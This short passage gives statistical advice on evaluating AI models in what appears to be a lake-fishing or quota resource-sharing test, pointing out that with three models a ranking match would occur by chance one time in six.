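The experimenter should report each model's results separately before averaging them. The experimenter could also check whether the models that do worst in the lake also do worst with the quota, but with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. A company using fishing scores to choose between models would need a test with more models.
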